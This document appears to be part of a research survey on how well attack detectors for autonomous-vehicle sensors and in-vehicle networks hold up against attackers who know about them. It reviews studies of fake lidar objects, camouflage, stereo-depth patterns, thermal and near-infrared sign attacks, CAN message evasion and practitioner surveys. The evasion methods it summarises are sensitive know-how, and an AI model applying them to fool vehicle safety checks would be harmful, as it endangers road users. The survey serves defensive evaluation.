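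## Tests of attack detectors for vehicle sensors and networks

A detector for medical images usually examines one scan at a time. A detector in a vehicle can check more data for consistency, because the vehicle observes the same stretch of road many times a second, often with several kinds of sensor. Cameras capture colour and shape, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures them with radio waves. Some experimental vehicles also exchange sensor data with others nearby.

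### What a false car has to get right

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) staged an attack on a car turning right at a green light. They used recordings from three real cars on a test track and assumed that the cars shared their lidar data. The attacker's car, waiting on another road, added a nonexistent car to the data it shared, on a course across the victim's path. The false car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and the victim's driving software stopped the car to give way.

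To pass every possible check, the false car would have to meet several conditions together:

- Its laser points must lie where a real sensor could have recorded them. A laser pulse stops at the first solid surface, so there should be no points directly behind the car's near side.
- It must move like a car. At 36 km/h, it should advance one metre between lidar frames a tenth of a second apart.
- Any camera with a view of the spot must show a car there too.
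- No other vehicle with a view of the spot may report the road as empty.

Changing an attack to evade a detector can make the attack less effective. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that perception software accepts a false car more readily if the car has dense laser points on several sides, which no single real sensor would record. A check called CARLO, which looks for pulses that seem to have passed through a solid object, caught 78% of their attacks with 4% false alarms. When they limited such pulses, CARLO caught 64% with 15% false alarms, and the attack's success rate fell by only 5.6%. When they avoided such pulses entirely, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

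Comparing lidar data with camera images adds a check that an attacker cannot pass by rearranging laser points. But LIFE, which makes this comparison, caught only about 80% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 26%, partly because both sensors make mistakes about distant objects. The comparison also helps less if the attacker can attack both sensors, as Abrar and Hariri (2023) point out in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*.

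### Attackers who ignore the detector

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm attacks on cameras could do, then built a detector for them. In a driving simulator, two AI drivers, Transfuser and Interfuser, followed a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning each decision changed what the car encountered next. Some attacks blurred the camera images, as sound waves can do by disturbing an image stabiliser. Others added coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can, or made small digital changes that produced false objects.

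The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Constant blur cut it from 100 to 0.1 for Transfuser and from 74 to 1.5 for Interfuser. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, cut Transfuser's score to 36. Other results were erratic. With the strongest interference in every fourth frame, Transfuser scored 100, but with the same interference in every eleventh frame it scored 22. All the drives used one route, so small differences between attacks mean little.

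Sahu and colleagues tested the detector on recorded images to which they had added the attacks, not during these drives. The detector compares the overlapping views of three cameras with one another and with the views from a twentieth of a second earlier, then labels the images as clean or as one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly.

This perfect score offers limited reassurance because the detector was tested on the same three attacks it had trained on. A method that learned only from clean images could partly separate the blur from normal driving, but not the stripes or false objects. The test also included only 1,780 clean samples, all from one route. The detector raised no false alarms on them, but that result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 1 in 600, which at 20 frames a second would mean one every 30 seconds.

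Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that an attack by someone who did know would be physically hard, because it would need very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic waves, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible for the blur and the stripes, although the simulator applied both as image effects and nobody tried to produce them with real waves. The argument does not apply to the false objects, which come from digital changes to the image.

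Abrar and Hariri carried out a physical attack on a model car 39 cm long. They blinded its depth camera with a laser and recorded its speed, steering and distance to obstacles, to train a detector to tell normal driving from abnormal. Blinding a camera is a crude attack, however, and is not designed to keep the car's behaviour looking normal.

### Attacks that keep the motion plausible

Motion checks look for changes that real objects do not make. In a test case from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a car recognises a stop sign in three successive frames, and in the fourth an attack turns it into a speed limit sign. Each frame could look normal on its own, but signs do not change as a car approaches. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies the same idea to positions.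 Its detector uses earlier motion to predict where objects should be, and the paper reports that it found 91% of false cars.

PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether an object's movement matches the label the task model gives it. The task model draws a box around each object, and PercepGuard predicts the object's type from how its box moves and changes size. If the box moves like a car's but the task model labels the object a pedestrian, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Its designers reported a detection rate of 99% with 5% false alarms.

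PercepGuard did less well in an outside test. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) used 147 sequences in which an attack made a task model mistake cars for pedestrians, and PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.78. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are true, and its maximum is 1.

PercepGuard did far worse against attacks that did not create such a mismatch. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts the boxes slightly, so that the victim wrongly predicts where another vehicle will go. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack that draws a target-following drone closer. One version is designed to keep the target's apparent motion consistent, and PercepGuard detected 2.8% of these attacks, less than its reported false alarm rate on clean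 input. The drone test used the published PercepGuard model, which its designers built to distinguish road users such as cars and pedestrians, so the unfamiliar setting may explain part of the failure. The drone is the only example here outside road traffic, and the result may not carry over to airliners, trains or ships.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an unchanging camouflage pattern that can produce plausible false motion. The object's apparent position drifts steadily as the viewing angle changes, which causes needless braking. The researchers tested the camouflage on public datasets rather than on real vehicles. They expect checks across sensors and over time to reduce the problem but not remove it.

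### A patch defence and three aware attacks

A printed patch or patterned clothing can make a camera system miss the person wearing it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that measures how strongly brightness varies at each place in an image, from fine detail to coarse. Where the variation exceeds a threshold, it blurs the image before the task model processes it. The defence raises no alarm, so it is not strictly an attack detector, but an attacker has to evade its threshold much as they would a detector's.

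The researchers attacked the defence with full knowledge of how it works. One version optimised the patch against the blurring step and the task model together. Another added a penalty for strong variation, and a third kept the patch's contrast low enough to stay under the threshold. The table gives the average precision, which measures how completely and correctly the task model finds people. Without the defence, an ordinary task model scored 96% on clean images and 37% on images with a patch.

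| Aware attack | Defence with an ordinary task model | Defence with an adversarially trained task model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised against the whole system | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Penalty for strong variation | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Low contrast | 58.8% | 92.7% |

The low-contrast patch was most effective against the ordinary model and least effective against the adversarially trained one, which had learned to resist faint patterns. The trained model scored only 55% without blurring, so the system needed both adversarial training and blurring. Larger patterns were still a problem for the combined system. Under the strongest aware attacks, it scored 62% against a patch printed on a T-shirt, 70% against clothes covered in a repeating pattern, and 55% against camouflage clothing.

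Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that any pattern weak enough to stay under the threshold must consist of small pixel changes, which adversarial training covers. Their proof shows only the converse, that small pixel changes produce weak variation. A large, evenly coloured area can change many pixels greatly and have almost no variation inside it. The attack with the penalty could in principle have found such smooth patterns, but its two goals had a fixed weighting, the weakness that Bryniarski and colleagues found in earlier attacks.

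The combined system scored 100% on videos of people wearing the printed clothing. But its makers designed the clothing to fool an undefended task model, and adversarial training without the blurring scored at least 99% on the same videos.

### When vehicles compare what they see

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also designed a detector for vehicles that share sensor data. The attacker controls a legitimate participant and can alter the data before sending it, so securing the communication channel does not prevent the attack. In their design, each vehicle sends the others a map that marks the area around it as free, occupied or unknown. The detector merges the maps and compares the result with the objects that the task model found in the shared data. A car reported on a free stretch of road suggests a false object, and an occupied stretch with no reported object suggests that the attacker has removed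 one.

The test of the detector used 300 simulated scenes with false cars and 300 with removed cars. Each scene had three to five cooperating vehicles, including the attacker. The attacker knew about the detector and sent a false map that agreed with the false data. The detector caught between 81% and 84% of the attacks, depending on the type of attack. The paper's summary gives 91.5%, perhaps because the lower figures include scenes in which the attack itself had failed.

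The detector discards areas on which the maps disagree, so an attacker could also send a map that contradicts the honest ones. In the worst case, the victim can rely only on its own map. The next table shows how this affects the detection rate, which here covers the task model's ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

| Attack | All maps | Victim's own map only |
|---|---|---|
| False car in raw lidar data | 80.9% | 71.7% |
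| Removed car in raw lidar data | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| False car in partly processed data | 80.1% | 70.4% |
| Removed car in partly processed data | 42.5% | 28.7% |
| False car in a list of finished detections | 84.8% | 78.1% |

The rates for removed cars are low even with all the maps, mainly because the task model also misses real objects beyond the maps' range. The fall to 24% is therefore from 38%, not 91.5%, and does not mean that 76% of the attacks went unnoticed. Contradicting the other maps is also risky for the attacker, because any conflict shows that something is wrong, and a conflict with the victim's own map reveals who caused it.

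The detector works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the spot in question. In the simulations, maps from honest vehicles covered 96% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Adding a second attacker lowered the detection rate by 5% on average. The false alarm rate was low for false cars but about 14% for false pedestrians, because small map errors matter more when the object is small.

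### Shifts too small to contradict

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, designed an attack to pass such checks. The attacker again controls one of the cooperating vehicles, but makes a real car appear up to half a metre from its true position instead of inventing or removing one. If a four-metre car appears half a metre to the side, it covers about two square metres of road that other vehicles see as free. This is too small an area for the 2023 detector, which ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. Over several frames, the victim's software can mistake the shifts for the start of a lane change and brake.

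With the false alarm rate set at 5%, a detector that flagged inputs at random would catch 5% of these attacks. The 2023 detector caught between 5% and 13%, and two detectors that compare the vehicles' data across the whole scene caught between 4% and 9%.

The attack was much less harmful on real recordings than on simulated ones. In simulated recordings, it made the victim predict that the other car would come within three metres in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the attacker's knowledge and the victim's software. In recordings from real vehicles, the figure was 7% to 11%, based on about 45 cases. When the victim's car could react in a closed-loop simulation, the attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs. In another 10 runs, the attack made a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way, and the victim braked dangerously late in 4.

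Zhang, Zhang and Mao also built a new detector that compares the vehicles' data for one nearby object at a time, so that data for the whole scene does not mask a small discrepancy. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated recordings and 49% to 53% on real ones. It also detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs.

An attacker who knew about this detector could make the attack harder to detect by not amplifying the false data. The full attack amplifies that data to outweigh the honest data, and the detector mostly picks up the amplification. In single-frame tests on simulated data, a version without amplification still moved the car roughly as intended in 42% to 68% of cases, and the detector caught only 9% to 15% of attempts. Zhang, Zhang and Mao do not present their detector as a complete defence. They tested academic software, and commercial systems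 may have undisclosed defences.

The full attack took about 36 milliseconds per frame, well within the 100 milliseconds between lidar frames, although it ran on a powerful server. This is some evidence against the suggestion by Sahu and colleagues that aware attacks may need too much computing for real-time use.

### Messages inside the vehicle

An attacker with access to a vehicle's internal network can send false messages without tampering with the sensors. Most vehicles use the controller area network (CAN), which broadcasts each message to every control unit and does not verify the sender. A message contains an identifier and up to eight bytes of data, such as a speed reading or a command. Intrusion detectors check for messages with unusual timing or contents.

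Disguising a false message is harder in one respect than altering a picture, because the message still has to work. It needs an identifier that the control units accept, and each byte must be a whole number from 0 to 255. The disguise must also preserve the effect the attacker wanted, so the attack fails if changing a false speed reading to look normal also makes it correct.

Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested five detectors on messages from a real car running on a test stand. They changed each data byte by at most 1 or 5 and left the identifier and length alone. They calculated the changes using one detector, a neural network, and tried the same altered messages on the other four, which were simpler. All five missed significantly more attacks when the messages were altered, but they largely resisted attempts to provoke false alarms.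 Each detector classifies messages one at a time, so the results do not cover detectors that use timing or sequences.

The altered messages were valid, but Hossain and Moriano do not claim that the messages would still have the intended effect on the car. A change of 5 might hardly matter in a speed reading, but it could make the message useless if it altered a byte that holds a checksum, which the receiver uses to spot transmission errors.

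*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) examined sequences of messages and whether an attacker's alterations preserved their meaning. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector reduced its performance by up to 60%. One who had only the detector's training data reduced it by up to 39%, and one who had to train a substitute detector on similar data reduced it by up to 43%. When the attacker lacked full knowledge, the alterations sometimes made the attack easier to detect. The 43% figure may be too high because the substitute's training data came from the same collection as the detector's, whereas a real attacker would have to record messages from a similar car.

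Retraining can restore a detector's performance against a known attack. Longari and colleagues cite a test on in-vehicle Ethernet, a faster kind of network, in which an attack lowered the detection rate to 2% and retraining on altered messages brought it back to about 98%. As with adversarial training for images, this protection may not extend to new attacks.

Tests with aware attackers are still uncommon for these networks. *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples* (2022) mentions only one earlier study that dealt directly with adversarial examples on CAN. In February 2026, Hossain and Moriano discussed four earlier studies of attacks on vehicle intrusion detectors. Some new detectors still rely on older assumptions about the attacker. *CANMentor* (2026), published in November, considers attackers who flood the network, send random or false messages, or replace genuine messages while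 keeping their usual timing, but not attackers who adjust message contents to get past the detector.

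## Tests on production vehicles

Most of the vehicle experiments described so far used simulators, recordings or research software. Some researchers have tested production cars, but they attacked the task model that reads traffic signs, not an attack detector. No published field test of an attack detector in a production vehicle appears to exist. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how well attacks work on commercial cars and left tests of defences on such cars to future work.

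Their measurements still matter for attack detectors because they show how much of an attack's laboratory success carries over to a product. The tests also cover the car as sold, so the results include the effect of any undisclosed attack detector, although nobody outside the manufacturer could separate that effect from the effect of a good task model.

### The dispute over altered stop signs

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether an altered road sign could fool a moving car. Evtimov and colleagues had made stop signs that a task model misread, some covered with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign and others with stickers. They photographed the signs from many angles and filmed them from a car. But their task model was a classifier, which labels a picture that shows little except the sign. They cropped each frame to the sign and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels first. A car has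 to find the sign in the scene before classifying it, which it does with an object detector.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping had removed most of the effects of distance and angle, so the original experiment barely tested whether the patterns could survive them. Object detectors also rarely draw a box exactly around a sign, so the pattern's position in the box would shift slightly between frames. YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, which probably gives an attacker more to change. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that worked on an object detector, not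 that detectors were immune.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) searched for patterns that would each hide a stop sign from a detector in many video frames. They printed three of them, stuck them on a real sign and filmed it from a passing car. Tiny changes were enough to hide the sign in a single still image, but a pattern had to be conspicuous to work across distances and angles. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign succeeded only occasionally.

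The next table shows how often Faster R-CNN found the sign. It found every unaltered sign in the videos used for the digital test.

| Pattern | Added to video digitally | Printed and filmed | Real sign near the printed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large pattern | 1% | 65% | 58% |
| Second large pattern | 9% | 43% | 48% |
| Extremely large pattern | 3% | 37% | 74% |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly as digital edits, but only the most extreme one clearly worked when printed. The altered signs were easier to find because they were 30 inches across, while the real ones were 20. The comparison may therefore somewhat understate how well the attacks worked.

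Smoothing the image undid the tiny changes to a single still image but barely helped with the printed signs. With the extreme pattern, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 85 of 209 frames after smoothing, up from 78. An attack detector that looks for fine noise could also miss printed signs, because a pattern has to be coarse to work once it is printed and seen from a distance.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

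Before Wang and colleagues began their tests, other researchers had published several physical attacks on sign recognition, with reported success rates averaging 51.6%. Most of the papers had tested research models. A few had tested a commercial car, but only one car model each.

Wang and colleagues used three published attack methods to compute patterns for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs against two public object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They then drove four commercial car models towards the altered signs at 5 mph on a rooftop on sunny afternoons, with three runs for each combination of sign, method, detector and car. They had no access to the cars' own sign recognition models, so each attack depended on the patterns transferring from the public detectors to the cars. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, called this the first large-scale evaluation of sign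 recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The systems tested made up at least a third of those sold in the United States in 2023.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, about an eighth of the average in the original papers. To produce that rate, the other two combinations must have succeeded in every run, and attacks on the stop-sign recognition of a car labelled C2 did succeed 100% of the time. To avoid exposing C2, Wang and colleagues list five models although they tested only four, so a buyer cannot find out which car it is.

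Three runs are too few to say much about any one combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 16. The 28 failed combinations are stronger evidence together, since they amount to 84 runs without a success.

The result is also specific to attackers who build a pattern on a public model and get no feedback from the car. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, point out that someone who owns the same car model can see on the dashboard how the car reads a manipulated sign. Even at a success rate of 1 in 15 combinations, an owner who tried a few dozen might well find one that worked.

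Speed may matter too. A camera that records 10 frames a second takes about 130 pictures over the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 mph (8 km/h), but about 22 at 50 km/h. Driving slowly gives the car more chances to recognise a sign that someone is trying to hide, so hiding attacks might succeed more often on an ordinary road than on the rooftop.

### What a car remembers

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars had what they call spatial memorisation. Once one of these cars has recognised a sign, it keeps the result, even if it briefly loses sight of the sign, until the sign no longer matters, for example because the car has passed it.

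This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to succeed every time the car looks, because a single recognition stays in memory. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Suppose the car makes n independent observations, a hiding attack works with probability p in each, and an appearing attack with probability q in each. Then

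P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a hiding attack must work in all 20 observations and works 90% of the time in each, it succeeds overall only 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. An appearing attack that needs to work only once, and works 10% of the time in each observation, succeeds overall 88% of the time. Measuring success frame by frame would therefore overrate the hiding attack and underrate the appearing attack.

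Frames from one camera are not independent, however. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same sign in the same light and from almost the same angle, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the other. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, they would count as a single observation, and the overall rates would be 90% and 10% again. Frames from real drives fall between full independence and full dependence. Wang and colleagues' formulas contain two to five memory segments rather than 20 frames.

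| Independent observations | Hiding, 90% in each | Appearing, 10% in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues report that the gap between the success rates of hiding and appearing attacks can reach 93.8 percentage points or more. Five observations would be enough to produce a gap of that size. With even odds in each, hiding would work about 3% of the time and appearing about 97%. They also found that an attack's success rate against the task model alone can differ by about 50 points from its success rate against the whole system.

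Distance is one reason that a detector misses a sign in many frames together. In the 2017 drive-by videos, one of the printed signs, filmed against trees, went undetected by Faster R-CNN in 15 of 17 distant frames, 1 of 12 at medium range and none of 8 close up. The attack worked in 43% of the frames overall, but a car that remembers the signs it detects would almost certainly have recognised this one on every drive, because the pattern stopped working as the car came near. A brighter version of the most extreme pattern, also filmed against trees, went undetected in 34 of 35 frames. The one remaining frame would have been enough for a car that stores a sign after a single sighting. Requiring several sightings makes it harder to fool a car with a false sign but easier to hide a real one.

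Poor transfer from the public models to the cars' own models is a more likely explanation than spatial memory alone for why so few attacks worked on the commercial cars. Car C1 resisted every attack without spatial memory, while C2 had it and was still vulnerable. Only the manufacturers could check whether poor transfer was the cause.

### An attack detector that checks every frame

The same arithmetic applies to an attack detector that examines each frame and raises an alarm if any of them looks suspicious, because an attacker has to evade it in every frame. If the attacker has a 90% chance of evading it in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of evading it in all of 20 frames is about 12%. A detector that performs poorly on single images could therefore do well on video.

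But every additional frame is another chance for a false alarm. At 10 frames a second, the detector checks 36,000 frames an hour. A false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for a hospital, would produce 36 false alarms an hour. No one would accept a car that braked or handed back control that often. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours of driving, the detector could wrongly flag only 1 frame in 36 million.

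The obvious remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row. The following table assumes independent frames, an attack that lasts for 20 frames, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame. It compares a detector that flags half the attacked frames with one that flags only 10% because the attacker knows about the detector and works to evade it.

| Rule for an alarm | Attacks caught, 50% of frames flagged | Attacks caught, 10% of frames flagged | False alarms |
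|---|---|---|---|
| Any suspicious frame | over 99.9% | 88% | 36 an hour |
| Two in a row | 98% | 16% | 1 in 28 hours |
| Three in a row | 79% | 2% | 1 in 28,000 hours |

Waiting for two frames removes 99.9% of the better detector's false alarms with little downside, but it lets most attacks past the weakened detector. The benefit of combining frames therefore depends on how well the detector handles, in a single frame, an attacker who knows about it, and that has to be judged from the laboratory tests.

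Correlation between frames makes the real figures worse for both false alarms and missed attacks. If low sun or an unusual billboard looks suspicious for a second, it produces ten flagged frames in a row and sets off an alarm under any of the three rules, so one false alarm in 28,000 hours is far too optimistic. A pattern that passes in one frame also tends to pass in the next, so the rule that any suspicious frame triggers an alarm would catch fewer than 88% of the attacks on the weakened detector. An evaluator can find out how often a car would raise an alarm by counting alarms per hour in long recordings of ordinary driving, but not from a rate per frame.

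Repeated observations help an attacker who wants to cause an alarm, just as they help one who fakes a sign. If a projected pattern has a 10% chance of looking suspicious in each of 20 independent frames, it has an 88% chance of triggering the most sensitive rule, which raises an alarm after one suspicious frame. Requiring two suspicious frames in a row reduces this to 16%.

### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

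Several teams published physical tests in 2026 that used commercial sensors, some on moving vehicles. The teams paired these sensors with research models or general driving software. Their results are closer to a real product's behavior than simulation results are, but they do not show how a particular production car would respond.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, tested stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two pictures taken side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, according to the standard formula

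Z = f · B / d

Here Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the two lenses and d is the shift in pixels. If f times B is 80, a shift of 8 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

The software measures the shift by finding the same point in both pictures, which is difficult on a striped surface because the stripes look alike. If it matches a stripe to its neighbour 4 pixels away, it measures a shift of 4 or 12 pixels instead of 8, and places the object at 20 metres or at less than 7. The attacker needs only a simple repeating pattern, without the optimisation that most adversarial examples require.

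Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two popular commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435, along with two widely used matching algorithms, three learned models and one model that combines stereo images with lidar. With the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack could trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The tests at speeds of up to 40 km/h were run in a simulator.

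Half a second is only five frames at 10 frames a second. An attacker who makes an obstacle seem too close, like one who fakes a sign, may need to succeed only briefly. Making an obstacle seem farther away is more like hiding a sign, because the car gets another chance to measure the distance correctly in each new frame.

Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence that uses the similarity scores from the matching step to find and suppress suspect distances. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team tested its approach in simulations and with a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test site. This is one of the closest things to a field test of a defence, although the designers were testing their own research prototype.

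Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same fault without an attacker, because they have the same kind of repeating pattern. A detector that treated every such pattern as an attack would raise false alarms on ordinary streets. Correcting the distance, as the Florida team tries to do, is useful whether or not an attack caused the error.

*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures which misled learned stereo depth models in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures made the patches much more effective. A failed physical test may therefore mean only that the attacker has not yet found the right design.

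### Heat and infrared light

Thermal cameras help vehicles find pedestrians at night and in fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three, the FLIR Boson, InfiRay T2S and FPV XK-C130, with three object detectors adapted to thermal images and two models that combine thermal and ordinary camera images. A heat source near the road could disrupt how a camera adjusts contrast or calibrates itself. In drives at up to 40 km/h, the object detectors missed up to 100% of pedestrians, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time.

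Some false obstacles appeared minutes after the attack had ended, because the camera had built the heat pattern into its calibration. Such an error is extremely correlated between frames, so a rule that waits for an obstacle to persist would accept it. A search for the heat source might find nothing, since the attacker could already have removed it. The false obstacle might still be detectable because it stays at the same place in the image while the car moves.

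The same team designed three methods to suppress these errors before the image reaches the task model. One cut the loss of average precision caused by the contrast fault from 50% to 4%, and the methods for the other faults removed all the false obstacles in the outdoor tests. Each method detects the trace of a known fault in the camera's processing, so these results do not show how well the methods would work against an unfamiliar attack.

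Zimmer and colleagues projected patterns onto traffic signs in near-infrared light, which many vehicle cameras detect but people cannot see. The equipment cost less than $50. They aimed to have each sign classified as a specific wrong one, such as a stop sign as a speed limit. Success rates reached 100% in some conditions, and the tests included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter, but filters cost money and make cameras perform worse in low light and at detecting lane markings.

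Existing defences also did little against this attack, so Zimmer and colleagues built a detector for infrared patterns on signs. It reached an F1 score of 99%, but that score depends on how common attacks are in the test. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean signs has an F1 score of 99% when half the signs are attacked, but about 2% when 1 sign in 10,000 is.

Zimmer and colleagues reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, and the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi. Their experiments used research models, so the results do not show whether the attack would fool any of those companies' products. The rooftop tests give some reason to expect a lower success rate on a production car, but C2's stop-sign recognition shows that a particular car can fail every time.

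## Surveys of practitioners, recorded incidents and attackers' incentives

Researchers can often fool attack detectors in tests, but real attackers may not try. They need a motive and some access to the system, and will usually prefer an easier method if there is one. The evidence on whether they would try comes mostly from surveys of people who build AI systems, a few collections of incidents, and arguments about attackers' incentives.

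### What access outsiders have

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. They ran an anonymous, unpaid survey from April to July 2023 and recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About 42 respondents worked in healthcare and 25 for carmakers or their suppliers, but the published results do not separate these groups.

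The researchers asked about access to the model's training data, inputs, parameters and outputs. The table shows which of these respondents let third parties access. The researchers counted employees and clients separately.

| Access for third parties | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
| None | 25.1% |
| Submit inputs without seeing outputs | 7.4% |
| Everything except the parameters | 2.6% |
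| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | 3.4% |
| Incomplete answer | 25.1% |

A white-box evasion attack was possible on 4.1% of the systems (about 11), and a black-box attack on 34.6%. Most of the laboratory re-tests of detectors therefore assumed access that few outsiders have.

Grosse and colleagues also think that research on black-box attacks assumes too many queries. Of 11 published attacks they looked at, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Over a third allowed no queries, about 15% allowed fewer than 100, and about 15% set no limit. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

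Attackers who can submit inputs but see no outputs have to rely on transfer. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer between models trained on different data. The substitute-model test on medical images did not cover this case because the attacker had the same training data as the defender.

Respondents could report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. The figures for third parties also leave out insiders. In a hospital, an employee who can open the image archive may be a more realistic attacker than a stranger. The researchers also asked how easily an attack could be detected, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were not informative enough to use.

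### Incidents that practitioners reported

In an earlier survey, the same team asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen anyone circumvent their AI systems (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022). Of the 24 who said yes, nine gave no usable details, six described data breaches and four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

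Only five described attacks on machine learning itself. Two involved the training process. In one, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would take their jobs. The other three were evasion attacks. One respondent wrote about job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances, and two reported image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. Only the vehicle reports concern transport, and those respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

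That leaves one clearly deliberate case of evasion, in recruitment, among 139 respondents. Self-reports can be wrong, since people may mistake an ordinary failure for an attack or never notice a real one. Companies may also prefer not to disclose attacks, and one person declined to take part because of confidentiality. Only 18 respondents worked in healthcare. Even if attackers had targeted one healthcare system in 20, a group that small would contain no cases about 40% of the time.

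### Looking for adversarial examples in use

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022. This public collection then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. When they presented the work in 2023, they said they had found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

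They then examined a commercial system that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of well-known companies. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about half of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. These pages had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, restyled or missing company names, and misspelt words such as "password", all of which an attacker can produce without computing gradients.

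However, the study covers attacks that partly worked, not those that fooled the system completely, because the system would have confidently labelled those pages "harmless" and the analysts would never have seen them. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they cannot be certain how anyone made the 100 pages, since only the attackers could say.

They also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Contestants saw only a score from each detector. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven. One person alone did it in 12 days with 608 queries, while the winning pair used 320 queries but took all 42 days. The number of queries, researchers' usual measure of effort, is therefore a poor guide to how much work an attack takes. The result also shows that skilled people can defeat several detectors without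 access to their inner workings.

### The case for dealing with other risks first

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), argues that most real applications have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial examples. The paper is about robust task models rather than attack detectors, but much of its reasoning applies to both.

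The argument begins with the rarity of attacks. A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and these can outweigh the harm from the attacks it stops. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if

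z < A · p

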